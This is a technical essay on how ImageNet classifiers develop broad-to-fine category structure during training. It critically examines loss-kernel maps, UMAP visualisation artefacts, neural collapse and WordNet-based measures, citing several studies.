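Suppose the network does addition with one set of weights, $\theta_A$, and division with another, $\theta_B$, and the two sets don't overlap. The total training loss and the penalty for leaving the checkpoint are then each a sum of one term that depends only on $\theta_A$ and one that depends only on $\theta_B$. Since $p$ is the exponential of such a sum, it is a product of one distribution over $\theta_A$ and one over $\theta_B$, so the sampler disturbs the two sets independently. An addition problem's loss depends only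 on $\theta_A$ and a division problem's only on $\theta_B$, so the predicted covariance between the two losses is zero.

The measured kernel separated the two tasks, which shows that the method can recover a real division in a network's weights, at least in a clean case. ImageNet is a less clean case, because a feature such as an edge detector is useful for both dogs and ships. Adam and colleagues call it somewhat unrealistic to expect large networks to keep their mechanisms in separate weights. When weights are shared, there is no reason to expect the correlation between a dog and a ship to be exactly zero, and the kernel can only show degrees of relatedness.

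### The trained ImageNet classifier

The main experiment used Inception-v1, a convolutional network from 2014. On the map of the trained network, the groups broadly follow the WordNet tree, and the correlation between two images falls as their classes get farther apart in that tree.

Taxonomic lift puts a number on this without relying on the two-dimensional layout. Let $d(i)$ be the depth in WordNet of image $i$'s class, counted in links from the root. For each image, Adam and colleagues take the 30 images with the highest $R$, leaving out those with the same label. They then compute

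$$\mathrm{Lift}(d,d')=\frac{\Pr\big[i,j\text{ share an ancestor at depth }d'\;\big|\;j\in NN_{30}(i),\;d(i)=d\big]}{\Pr\big[i,j\text{ share an ancestor at depth }d'\big]},$$

where $NN_{30}(i)$ is the set of 30 neighbours.

The lift was higher for images whose classes lie deeper in the tree. It also peaked at shared ancestors of intermediate depth. Nearly any two images share an ancestor close to the root, so neighbours can't share one much more often than chance. Close to the classes themselves, each ancestor covers few classes, so excluding same-label pairs leaves few candidates.

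The increase with class depth may partly result from how the ratio is calculated. The numerator covers only images of a given depth, while the denominator covers all pairs, so deep classes in large families, such as dog breeds, would have higher ratios even with randomly chosen neighbours. This is a reason for caution when comparing curves, but it doesn't explain why correlation declines with distance in the tree.

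Kreer and colleagues also compared the training images that the covariance ranks as most influential in Inception-v1 with those picked by EK-FAC, an established method that approximates the curvature of the loss instead of sampling disturbed weights. The two methods often picked similar or identical images. For a picture of a terrier, both picked other terriers. So the neighbours aren't simply an accident of the sampler. However, this comparison also used a trained network.

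Images can cluster on a loss-kernel map for reasons other than what they show. Adam and colleagues trained another Inception-v1 after giving 1,000 training images the wrong label, which forced the network to memorise them. The mislabelled images formed their own cluster. The variance of their losses under disturbance was also about twice that of normal images (2.14 on average, compared with 1.11), probably because memorising an exception requires more precisely set weights than applying a shared feature. A cluster therefore shows that the network handles some images alike, but finding out why still requires looking at the images.

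### Five maps from one training run

For the developmental maps, Adam and colleagues computed the kernel at several checkpoints of an Inception-v1. They number the checkpoints by training step but do not give the training batch size alongside the maps. The batch size of 256 in their settings is for the sampler. The last two columns below convert the steps to epochs for two common batch sizes.

| Step | What the map shows | Epochs at 256 images per step | Epochs at 1,024 images per step |
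|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no structure, apart from a few outliers | 0 | 0 |
| 710 | A rough gradient from animals to things | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 1,388 | Clusters begin to form, with dogs among the earliest | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| 3,290 | Many subgroups are distinct | 0.66 | 2.6 |
| 5,298 | Well-defined groups that follow WordNet | 1.06 | 4.2 |

The maps show the same order as the errors, using a different kind of measurement. They also cover a period that most of the error studies skip. If the batch size was 256, four of the five maps come from before the end of the first epoch, and even if it was 1,024, the division between animals and things would be visible by then. This fits the work of Alsallakh and colleagues, who could already see large blocks in AlexNet's confusion matrix after one epoch. It might also explain why ResNet-50 reached the accuracy threshold for two levels of the taxonomy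 at the same epoch in the work of Malashin and colleagues.

At step 710, animals and things lie at opposite ends of a gradient that Adam and colleagues describe as weak, with no clear boundary between them. Dogs are among the first to form a cluster, at step 1,388. If a category must form a distinct cluster on the map to count, it is not obvious that "animal" comes before "dog". The broad-to-fine reading requires counting the gradient as an early form of the broad category, which is reasonable but is a looser standard than the one applied to dogs.

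Adam and colleagues say that the geometry has stabilised by step 5,298 and describe the kernel as fully formed. The network may still have had more to learn at that point, since ResNet-50, a different network trained on the same images, was still getting better at telling kinds of animal apart dozens of epochs into its training. The developmental series also ends at step 5,298, so there is no later map to show whether the arrangement stayed the same.

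The five maps are limited evidence of the order in which groups appear. Lift is reported for the trained network, but for the checkpoints there are only the pictures and Adam and colleagues' descriptions of them. Lift could be calculated for the checkpoints too, since it needs only the lists of neighbours, which UMAP computes anyway. Plotting it against training step, separately for animals and dogs, would give better evidence of the order than the pictures do. The maps also come from a single run. Different starting weights or a different order of images could change which groups appear early, as Fröhlich and colleagues found for the most common wrong answers of their early networks.

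Repeating the series would be feasible. Each kernel takes three hours on four GPUs, so five checkpoints would take about 60 GPU-hours, and ten runs about 600. Adam and colleagues present the maps in an appendix, and in the main text they list using the kernel across checkpoints as future work, so it is fair to treat the maps as a first look.

### Colour at one setting, taxonomy at another

The localisation strength $\gamma$ can change what the map of a single, fully trained network shows. Adam and colleagues computed the kernel of Inception-v1 at a range of $\gamma$ values and measured how often neighbours matched in colour and in meaning. They grouped the images by their average red, green and blue pixel values to compare colour, and used WordNet to compare meaning.

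At low $\gamma$, neighbours matched in colour disproportionately often. As $\gamma$ increased, colour matches declined and WordNet matches rose sharply. At $\gamma=100$, for example, blue images had markedly low correlations with orange ones, while at $\gamma=1{,}300$ the correlations were much more even across colours. The maps likewise changed from broad neighbourhoods of similar colour and texture to tight groups of related classes.

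An approximation that Kreer and colleagues derive for networks near a minimum of the training loss helps explain what $\gamma$ does. To leading order,

$$K(x,x')\approx \mathbf g_x^{\top}(H+\gamma I)^{-1}\mathbf g_{x'},$$

where $\mathbf g_x$ is the gradient of the loss on image $x$, $H$ is the curvature of the training loss (as the sampler scales it) and $I$ is the identity matrix. In a direction with curvature $h$, the sampled weights have a variance of $1/(h+\gamma)$.

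If a fairly flat direction in weight space has curvature 10 and a steep one has curvature 1,000, then at $\gamma=100$ the sampler's variance is ten times as large in the flat direction (1/110 compared with 1/1,100). At $\gamma=4{,}000$, it is only about 1.25 times as large. A low $\gamma$ therefore makes the kernel mostly a measure of how images depend on weights that the training loss hardly constrains, while a high $\gamma$ makes it reflect all weights nearly equally. Perhaps the flat directions have more to do with colour, or perhaps large disturbances wreck the finer detectors first and leave crude cues like colour to determine the loss. The sweep over $\gamma$ doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

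Adam and colleagues compared kernels at different $\gamma$ using centered kernel alignment, a score that equals 1 when two kernels have the same structure. For $\gamma$ above roughly 900 to 1,500, the score was close to 1, so the exact value hardly mattered. The main map used 4,000. High values also require fewer draws, which fits the sampler's update rule. With the sweep's settings, each step removes 6.5% of the distance back to the checkpoint at $\gamma=1{,}300$ but only 0.5% at $\gamma=100$, so the chains take far longer to explore at low $\gamma$.

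However, this stable range was measured on a trained network, and the curvature of the loss changes during training. A value of $\gamma$ that is high compared with the curvature at the end could be low compared with the curvature at step 710, or the reverse. The table of sampler settings also does not include the checkpoint series. This matters because raising $\gamma$ on a finished network changes the map from vague, colour-based neighbourhoods to tight semantic clusters, which looks similar to development during training. Repeating the series at several values of $\gamma$, and reporting the colour lift at each checkpoint, would show how much of the change comes from the network rather than from the choice of $\gamma$.

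### Why the maps can't date single classes

Adam and colleagues perfectly recovered the labels of images from the kernel of an untrained network after only ten steps of the sampler. Because the network had not yet learned anything about the images, the label information came from the loss, which is computed using the labels.

The last layer adds a constant $b_c$ to the score of each class $c$. If noise increases the constant for "Norfolk terrier", the network gives that class a higher probability for every image, so the loss falls on all images with that label and rises slightly on all the others. The losses of images with the same label therefore rise and fall together, whatever the images show.

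The effect is easy to calculate. The gradient of the loss with respect to the constants is $\mathbf p-\mathbf y$, the network's list of probabilities minus the one-hot label. An untrained network gives each of the 1,000 classes a probability of about 0.001. For two images with the same label, the product of their gradients is then

$$1000\times0.001^2-2\times0.001+1=0.999,$$

and for two images with different labels it is −0.001. If the sampler disturbed only these constants, the correlation would be 1 within a label and about −0.001 between labels. The label alone would determine the whole kernel.

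Adam and colleagues remove this artefact by deleting all links between images with the same label before UMAP builds its graph. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves the maps with no direct evidence about single classes. Two pictures of Norfolk terriers can end up close together only through their links to the same images of other classes. The maps can show dogs forming a group, and perhaps terriers within it, but not when the network starts to treat Norfolk terriers as a separate class. Errors and accuracy are better evidence for that last stage of the broad-to-fine order.

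The deletion also favours large families of classes. All 30 neighbours of a terrier image can still be dogs of other breeds. But the sample contains only about 20 images from "person" classes other than scuba diver, so some of a scuba diver image's neighbours must come from elsewhere. Dogs may have formed an early cluster partly because ImageNet has so many breeds.

The same calculation suggests that the labels don't artificially create the dog cluster either, at least through the last layer's constants. Suppose a partly trained network recognises dogs but can't tell breeds apart, and spreads its probability evenly over 100 breeds. For two dogs of different breeds, the product of the gradients is $100\times0.01^2-2\times0.01=-0.01$. For a dog and a vehicle, the product is zero if the network spreads its probability for the vehicle over vehicle classes only. Noise in these constants therefore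 pushes breeds very slightly apart, because raising the score of one breed takes probability away from the others. The similarity among dogs on the maps must come from other weights.

This may also be why the map at step 0 is nearly blank, even though photographs of dogs have many visual similarities. In an untrained network, each class's weights in the last layer are random, so a change in the penultimate representation that helps one label has almost no systematic effect on another. Two pictures of dogs with different labels would have nearly unrelated losses even if their representations were almost identical. An untrained network's representations could therefore have structure even if its loss-kernel map is empty, and measuring distances between the representations would check this directly.

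### Checkpoints far from a minimum

Adam and colleagues describe the kernel as a probe of the region of low loss around a trained network. At step 710, there is no such region nearby. The network still misclassifies most images, and the loss slopes steeply downwards in some directions.

The sampler can still run there, but it drifts downhill until the pull back to the checkpoint balances the slope. Setting the two terms of the update rule equal gives a drift of

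$$-\frac{n\beta}{\gamma}\,\nabla\bar L(\theta^*),$$

if the slope stays about the same over that distance. With the settings of the main experiment, $n\beta/\gamma$ is 0.005, so the samples would centre on the point that a single ordinary training step with a learning rate of 0.005 would reach. The sampler isn't secretly training the network much further. But the weights it visits are mostly a random cloud around the checkpoint, and "low-loss" is no longer a good description of them.

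The kernel is still meaningful at such a checkpoint. When $\gamma$ is much larger than the curvature and the disturbances are small, the approximation by Kreer and colleagues reduces to the dot product of two gradients divided by $\gamma$, and $R$ becomes the cosine of the angle between them. Two images are then similar if a small change in the weights that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other. On this reading, the dog cluster at step 1,388 means that weight changes that help the network with one breed tend to help it with other breeds. This doesn't guarantee that the network can tell dogs from other animals, although the two are likely to occur together.

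Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) follow the same covariance through training in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* and test it against an independent measurement. They argue that it is well defined at any point because it requires neither a minimum nor the inverse of the curvature matrix, which older methods need. One objection is that a network early in training hasn't yet seen many of the training images. They reply that the covariance describes the effect of introducing an unseen image, or of giving more weight to one the network has already seen.

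Their test uses a small version of the task from Saxe and colleagues, in which a two-layer linear network learns the properties of eight living things. Lee and colleagues retrained the network with one item left out and recorded how this changed the loss on the other items throughout training. These changes agreed well with those predicted from the covariance at high $\gamma$ and small step sizes. The plotted curves use the settings with the highest agreement, so they slightly overstate how well the method works, but agreement varied smoothly across settings, so the result doesn't depend on one particular combination.

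They also removed items for only short periods of training. Removing an item did the most damage when its influence, as measured by the covariance, was at its peak. This supports the view that the covariance at a checkpoint reflects learning at that moment.

The sign of the covariance changed during training. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" reduced the loss on "sparrow", so their covariance was positive. Later, while the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" increased the loss on "sparrow", and the covariance became negative. This harmful influence peaked when the network's internal states for mammals and birds diverged.

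Measured by the distance $1-R$, the dog and the sparrow would first move closer together than unrelated items and then further apart than unrelated items, with the greatest separation while the network is still learning to distinguish them. A widening gap on a loss-kernel map could thus mean that the network is still learning a distinction, and the gap might shrink once it has learned it. However, Lee and colleagues tracked the raw covariance in this experiment rather than the correlation, so the maps of Adam and colleagues may not follow the same course. Unlike ImageNet's labels, the toy network's targets also overlapped.

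Lee and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect peaks as well. Suppose the sampled weights fall into two groups, an old solution and a new one, with shares $\pi$ and $1-\pi$. If the new solution changes the average loss on two images by $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$, the switching adds

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\,\Delta'$$

to their covariance. If both losses fall by 2, this adds 1 when the shares are equal and only 0.36 when they are 90% and 10%. Images that benefit from the same new solution would therefore look most alike in the middle of the transition.

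This argument is harder to apply to ImageNet checkpoints. A sampler with a high $\gamma$ stays close to one set of weights and may never visit the other solution, so the peak may not appear at the setting that gives the cleanest semantic map. The theory also describes an idealised Bayesian learner that considers all possible weights at once, whereas real training follows a single path through them. Lee and colleagues say that connecting the two is the main theoretical gap in their work.

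## Evidence from representations, up to neural collapse

An image's representation, unlike its loss, does not depend on its label, so a map of representations can keep the links between images of the same class and show individual classes. Malashin and colleagues drew such maps for the penultimate layer of ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, over 350 epochs of training. On the training images, broad groups separate first, then smaller groups form inside them, and by the end each class is an isolated cluster.

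### Maps over 350 epochs

The training settings come from *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020). Training continues until the network classifies almost every training image correctly. It uses only 600 images per class, without the usual random crops and flips, so accuracy on validation images was only 65%. With 256 images per step, an epoch is about 2,340 steps, less than half the usual length.

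The maps colour each class by its WordNet distance from "tabby cat". After the first epoch, the classes closest to the tabby cat lie near one another but are not yet separate. The video *Evolution of UMAP Embeddings in ResNet-50* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) shows the maps for 50,000 training images and 50,000 validation images side by side. (Despite the title, its description names ResNet-152.) Artifacts separate from animals early, and subclusters then emerge within these groups. Late in training, the training images converge into one cluster per class, while the validation images keep some of the hierarchy.

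The last stage depends on how closely the network fits its training images as well as on training time. When Malashin and colleagues added random horizontal flips, ResNet-152 no longer reached 100% accuracy on the training images, and the classes did not collapse into isolated clusters.

Isolated clusters are also weaker evidence than they seem that the representation has lost the relations between classes. By default, UMAP links each image to 15 neighbours, and with 50 images per class on the map, all 15 can come from the image's own class. Then no links hold the Norfolk terriers near the Norwich terriers, even if the two breeds are still unusually close in the representation. Malashin and colleagues also mapped the average representation of each class, with one point per class, so every link joins two different classes. On this map, the WordNet groups gradually faded but stayed visible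 until the last epoch. Malashin and colleagues think this is because averaging removes noise, but the way UMAP picks neighbours could also explain it.

### Comparing class distances with WordNet

To measure the hierarchy, Malashin and colleagues compared the distances between classes in the network with the distances between them in WordNet. They sampled training images from each class and split them into two equal sets, query images and support images. For each query image of class $i$, they found the distance $d$ to the nearest support image of class $j$. They then calculated the share $P_r(i,j)$ of query images for which $d$ is smaller than some radius $r$, and averaged it over all radii up to a maximum:

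$$\rho(i,j)=\frac{1}{r_{\max}}\int_0^{r_{\max}}P_r(i,j)\,dr.$$

This is the similarity of the two classes, and $1-\rho$ is their distance. The integral has a simpler form,

$$1-\rho(i,j)=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\min(d,\,r_{\max})\big]}{r_{\max}},$$

which is the average distance from an image of one class to the nearest image of the other, with long distances cut off at $r_{\max}$ and the result scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For example, if three Norfolk terriers lie 1, 2 and 6 units from their nearest Norwich terriers and $r_{\max}$ is 4, the distance between the breeds is $(1+2+4)/(3\times4)$, or about 0.58.

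The WordNet distance between two classes is the number of links on the shortest path between them in the full graph. Two classes with the same parent are two links apart. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, each with one distance in the network and one in WordNet. Malashin and colleagues call the correlation between the two sets of distances the cophenetic correlation coefficient, but its formula is the one for an ordinary linear correlation.

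In the top layers, the correlation between the network's distances and WordNet distances rose steeply in the first 5 epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then fell. Lower layers had lower correlations throughout. At 0.6, a straight-line fit to the WordNet distances accounts for about 36% of the variation in the network's distances, so the two agree only loosely.

The steep rise fits the accuracy results, which show that ResNet-50 had nearly mastered the superclasses by epoch 6. But a single correlation pools every level of the tree. About 42% of pairs consist of an animal and an artifact, so moving those two groups apart could produce much of the rise by itself. Calculating the correlation for pairs of animals only, and then for pairs of dogs, would show whether the finer levels came later.

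The correlation also depends on the maps, because Malashin and colleagues measured the distances in a 10-dimensional UMAP embedding. They had first tried Euclidean distances between the representations themselves. As a network learns to separate its classes, the similarity of a class to itself, $\rho(i,i)$, should increasingly differ from its similarity to other classes. The ratio of the two showed no such trend in the original space, but the gap grew as expected in the UMAP embedding. Malashin and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distances mostly reflect the whole cloud of images, whose density varies from place to place and changes during training, and that UMAP corrects for this by rescaling distances locally.

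That is a sensible reason, but it also means they chose the space in which the measure behaved as they expected. They report the WordNet correlation only for UMAP embeddings, so it is unclear whether the same curve would appear without them. Two simpler measures, the distance between class averages and a direct comparison of single images, gave similar correlations for ResNet-50's penultimate layer (0.61 and 0.58, compared with 0.59). But these also use the 10-dimensional embedding, so their agreement doesn't show whether the result depends on UMAP.

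The correlation doesn't depend on a viewer's judgement or on compressing the data into two dimensions. Its early rise is hard to dismiss as an artefact, because UMAP receives no information about classes and can place related ones together only if the neighbour graph already links them. The late fall could more easily be an artefact, because the graph can lose its links between classes while the classes stay related in the representation, as the maps of class averages suggest.

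### Neighbours in the original space

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) gives more direct evidence because it finds neighbours without any embedding. Doimo trained a ResNet-152 for 90 epochs and followed 90,000 images, 300 from each of 300 classes. The measurements use the class scores, which are just weighted sums of the penultimate layer's activations.

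After one epoch, about 90% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours were on the same side of the division between animals and objects, compared with roughly 50% expected by chance, since the two sides are similar in size. The division in the earliest maps therefore doesn't depend on UMAP. The share of neighbours from the image's own class mostly grew over the first 13 epochs.

Doimo also looked for clusters in the same space. The method estimates how densely the images lie around each point, finds the density peaks, and merges two peaks when the dip between them is too shallow to distinguish from chance. Before training, 67% of the images belonged to peaks containing more than 10,000 images. By epoch 13 no peaks of that size remained, and by epoch 55 about 75% of the images belonged to peaks containing 20 to 500, consistent with classes of 300 images.

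Doimo compared the peaks with the labels using the adjusted Rand index, a score that is 0 when two groupings agree only by chance and 1 when they are identical. The score for the 300 classes rose roughly linearly, reaching 0.45 at the end of training, long after the neighbours had mostly settled. The score for animals and objects stayed low throughout, because each group contained many separate peaks. The broad division was in place after one epoch when judged by neighbours, but the animals never formed a single cluster.

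Fine structure can also start early. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, a 2022 thesis, tracks clusters inside single classes, which are finer than the labels. In three ResNets, this clustering increased in the first few epochs and again around epoch 150, when the learning rate dropped. Both increases coincided with jumps in training accuracy. So broad groups may form faster than fine ones, but the finer ones start forming before the broad ones are complete.

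### Neural collapse

Training can continue after a network classifies every training image correctly, because the loss can still fall as the network becomes more confident. Papyan and colleagues studied this phase in three families of convolutional networks on seven datasets and found a common end state, which they named neural collapse. Let $\mu_c$ be the average penultimate representation of class $c$, $\mu_G$ the average over all classes, and $C$ the number of classes. Neural collapse has four properties:

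1. **Variability collapse.** The images of each class converge on their class average, so the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_W$, goes to zero. The definition in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) measures this relative to the covariance between classes, $\Sigma_B$, and requires $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger})/C\to0$, where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse.
2. **Equal spacing.** The centred averages $\mu_c-\mu_G$ converge to the same length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them to $-1/(C-1)$. This is the widest angle that $C$ vectors of equal length can all keep from each other. With four classes, the averages form a regular tetrahedron. The general figure is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.
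3. **Self-duality.** The last layer's weights for each class, $\mathbf w_c$, converge to the centred average of that class, apart from a common scale.
4. **Nearest class centre.** The network's answer becomes the class whose average is closest to the image's representation.

Equal spacing is what removes the taxonomy. If the centred averages have length 1, the distance between any two of them is

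$$\sqrt{\frac{2C}{C-1}},$$

or about 1.415 for 1,000 classes. A Norfolk terrier is then exactly as far from a Norwich terrier as from a container ship. One-hot labels are equally spaced too, and subtracting their average from each gives this same figure. A fully collapsed network has therefore arranged its training images just like the labels, and the similarity between the breeds, which came from the pictures, has disappeared from the distances. The WordNet correlation would not even be defined, since it requires some variation in the network's distances.

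Groups of classes lose their identity as well. The average of $n$ equally spaced class averages lies at a distance of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C-n}{n(C-1)}}$$

from the centre. For the 398 animal classes, this is only 0.039, and it would be 0.039 for any other 398 classes, including a random superclass. The geometry of the animals is then the same as that of any random group of their size.

The network still classifies images correctly. A linear probe could still separate animals from everything else, because the images have no spread around their class averages and even a small offset is enough. But an image's neighbours outside its own class would no longer tend to be related to it, and maps would show no hierarchy. Over the full course of training, distances between images first reflect broad categories, then finer ones, and finally no hierarchy.

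Networks trained on ImageNet collapse only partially. Malashin and colleagues describe the convergence of their ResNet-152 as moderate, similar to that of the ImageNet networks of Papyan and colleagues, and expect full collapse only from a larger network with longer training. The clusters that form also depend on the training labels. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into five ended with five clusters.

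### Collapse of superclasses

Malashin and colleagues also checked for neural collapse in the three top-level superclasses. They averaged the class means and weight vectors within each superclass, then measured the four properties as if the superclasses were classes. Variability collapse, self-duality and the nearest-centre property appeared earlier for the superclasses than for the classes, but the superclasses did not become equally spaced.

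Because the superclasses differ in size, we should not expect them to be equally spaced. If the classes were equally spaced, the averages of the 522 artifact classes, 398 animal classes and 80 others would lie 0.030, 0.039 and 0.107 from the centre, by the formula above. The average of the others would be more than three times as far out as that of the artifacts, so the superclasses could not be equally spaced too.

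Under full collapse, the superclasses would also no longer be compact. Every animal image would be at a distance of 1 from the centre, in one of 398 widely spaced clusters, while the average of all the animal images would be almost at the centre. So the early collapse of superclasses, though it resembles the final state of the classes, would disappear if training went on long enough.

These results all concern training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports that a ResNet-18 collapsed its CIFAR-10 training images but not its test images. It also reports several settings in which more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on new ones. The lack of collapse on test images agrees with the validation maps, which keep some hierarchy to the end. Whether a series of maps reaches the flat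 stage therefore depends on which images it shows. Adam and colleagues used validation images for their loss-kernel maps, so extending their series to the end of training might not have made it flat.

### Following fixed components

Chen and Bonner (2026), in *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, a conference abstract, follow training without UMAP or WordNet. They use principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the representations vary along them. Chen and Bonner calculated the components of a fully trained ResNet-50 and projected the activations from every epoch onto them. If $\mathbf v_k$ is the $k$-th component of the final network and $\mathbf h_t(x)$ the centred representation of image $x$ at epoch $t$, the quantity they follow is

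$$z_k(x,t)=\langle \mathbf v_k,\,\mathbf h_t(x)\rangle.$$

The components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one epoch. Those with less variance converged gradually, some only in the final epochs. Single neurons did not divide into early and late groups in this way. The components developed in the same order when Chen and Bonner added spatial constraints that made neurons with similar functions cluster together.

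The abstract does not identify what the components represent, so it does not establish a link to categories. Broad distinctions plausibly have high variance, since the division between animals and artifacts affects nearly every image, while the difference between two terriers affects only two classes in a thousand. Comparing each component with the WordNet groups would test this.

Using the final network's axes also introduces a bias. Suppose two components have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the representation at an earlier epoch differed from the final one only by a 10° rotation in their plane. The projection onto the first axis would correlate with its final values at more than 0.999. On the second axis, the correlation would be only about 0.49, because the rotation mixes in some of the large component, which outweighs the small one. The small component would therefore look much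 less developed than the large one, even though both are equally far from their final directions.

If Chen and Bonner measured convergence by a correlation of this kind, gradual rotation could produce part of the order they found. The comparison with neurons doesn't fully exclude this. Variance is probably spread more evenly over neurons than over principal components, so leakage would affect the neurons more equally. Calculating new components at each epoch and comparing whole groups of them would be a useful check.

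Fixed axes can also miss structure that the final network lacks. If an early checkpoint separated animals from objects along a direction that later training removed, a projection onto the final components would show little of that separation. In the extreme case of a fully collapsed network, the class averages vary equally in all 999 directions they occupy, so the principal components have no order. The analysis therefore works only if the final network has kept some of its hierarchy.

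Learning in order of variance isn't universal either. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) covers networks that compress and then reconstruct data from the Ising model, a grid of interacting magnetic spins. The reconstruction error fell at mostly the same time for the top 13 principal components of the training data. This doesn't contradict Chen and Bonner's result, because their networks, task and components were all different.

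### Separation that partly reverses

Classes can also move closer together again after they have separated. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024), in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They scaled every hidden representation to length 1 and measured the size of a class with $n$ images by its gyration radius $R$, where

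$$R^2=\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{x,y}\lVert x-y\rVert^2,$$

and the sum runs over all pairs of its images. They also measured the distance between the centres of the two classes.

Over the first 30 to 40 epochs, the two classes shrank and moved apart. They then slowly expanded and moved back towards each other, but never returned to where they had started.

The cause was a group of about 800 training images, out of 8,192, that the network still misclassified at the turning point. Ciceri and colleagues call these images stragglers. Fitting them reduces the separation that the network has already achieved for the other images. When Ciceri and colleagues removed the stragglers and trained again, the reversal disappeared, while removing the same number of random images made little difference. Training with random labels also eliminated the reversal. Two runs had about 85% of their stragglers in common,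 compared with 9% for random sets of the same size.

Odd and even digits are each a group of five digits, so this resembles an experiment on superclasses, though arbitrary ones. If something similar happens in ImageNet classifiers, a broad group could be most distinct on a map midway through training, and a narrowing gap afterwards would not mean the network was getting worse at the distinction.

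However, Ciceri and colleagues warn against expecting such a clear pattern in large networks. In their deeper networks, they measured only the first hidden layer, and layers closer to the output behaved differently. Their finding can hold alongside neural collapse, in which the classes keep tightening, because neural collapse concerns the penultimate layer of networks large enough to fit all their training images.

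### Layers and epochs

A broad-to-fine order also appears across the layers of a single trained network. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, searched for density peaks in the layers of a trained ResNet-152. The raw pixels form two main peaks, which roughly divide light images from dark ones. By layer 34, only one peak is left. At layer 97, two new peaks appear, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of artifacts, and at layer 142 they still contain 97% of the images. These two peaks then split within about ten layers, first into groups such as insects, birds and ships, and then into peaks for single classes.

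All these layers belong to one checkpoint, so the sequence shows how the finished network processes an image, but not which distinctions it learned first. The order of processing and the order of learning could still be connected, because layers near the input tend to settle earlier in training than layers near the output. If the layers near the input were enough to recognise an animal, the network would learn broad categories first simply because the layers they need settle first.

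Malashin and colleagues tested this with linear probes at several depths and checkpoints of ResNet-50, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer. Probes on intermediate layers were always worse at the three superclasses than probes on the top layer, so even the broad categories depend on the upper layers. In ResNet-18, probe accuracy rose from 73.2% after the first of four blocks to 79.6%, 87.7% and 95.5% after the next three. A classifier that always answered "artifact" would score 52.2%.

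The probes that Doimo trained on ResNet-152 gave somewhat different results. Accuracy on animals and objects stopped improving around layer 124, while accuracy on 300 classes kept rising until after layer 151. A deeper network may have layers left over once it has separated two broad groups. The probes were also trained on 250 images per class, compared with 10 for those of Malashin and colleagues. But layer 124 is more than 80% of the way through the network, so this result doesn't support the idea that the broad categories come from the lowest layers either.

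Networks can also differ in where training leaves them. In the output layer of the network that Doimo and colleagues examined, the peaks still form a tree that resembles the taxonomy, with mammals apart from other animals and similar dog breeds closely linked. The network was a standard pretrained one and the images came from its training set, so a classifier can finish training without reaching the flat stage.

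Classes also separate more gradually over training than across layers. In Doimo's ResNet-152, the share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours that belong to its own class jumped from 10% to 72% between layers 142 and 152, while the peaks for single classes formed gradually across all 90 epochs of training. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) reports that in VGG-16, another convolutional network, the agreement between clusters and labels also changed continuously during training in most layers.

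## What a sequence of maps can and cannot date

The maps of loss-kernel distances and the maps of penultimate representations both show animals separating from artifacts before smaller groups form. Dating these changes from the maps requires knowing which features come from the network and which come from UMAP, the program that drew the maps. UMAP is fairly good at keeping near neighbours together, but the gaps between clusters, their sizes and how cleanly they separate are much less reliable.

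### Gaps and cluster sizes

When UMAP lays out a map, it reduces a total to which every pair of images contributes. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ in the layout formula, two images with no link between them add

$$\log\!\left(1+\frac{1}{D^2}\right)$$

to this total, where $D$ is their distance on the page. Moving them from 1 unit apart to 2 lowers it by 0.47. Moving them from 10 units apart to 20 lowers it by only about 0.007. Once two clusters share no links, the total barely depends on how wide the gap between them is. The width mostly reflects where the clusters started and when the program stopped moving them.

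Cluster sizes mislead because UMAP gives each image its own distance scale. t-SNE adapts to local density in a similar way. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) tested the effect on two artificial clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and t-SNE drew them at about the same size. The data were already two-dimensional, so the loss of dimensions can't explain the distortion.

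Another test used three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. t-SNE's main setting, perplexity, is roughly a guess at how many close neighbours each point has. At a perplexity of 50 the spacing was about right, and at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities tried gave the right spacing. This is a problem for ImageNet, because a single map has to show 118 breeds of dog and three classes of people, and a perplexity that suits one group probably won't suit the other.

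### Weak clusters that look strong

A map can also make a weak grouping look strong, because adding the same amount to every distance doesn't change UMAP's link weights.

Suppose a dog image is at an average distance of 1 from other dog images and 2 from the images in the closest other group. The silhouette score, a common measure of separation, is the difference between these two averages divided by the larger one, which is 0.5 here. Adding 100 to every distance lowers the score to about 0.01, but UMAP still builds exactly the same graph.

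The same applies to the correlations behind a loss-kernel map. An image whose three closest neighbours have correlations of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 gets the same links as one whose closest neighbours have correlations of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.00, as long as the second image's other correlations are also lower by 0.50. Two checkpoints can therefore have equally crisp maps even if the correlations are far weaker at one of them.

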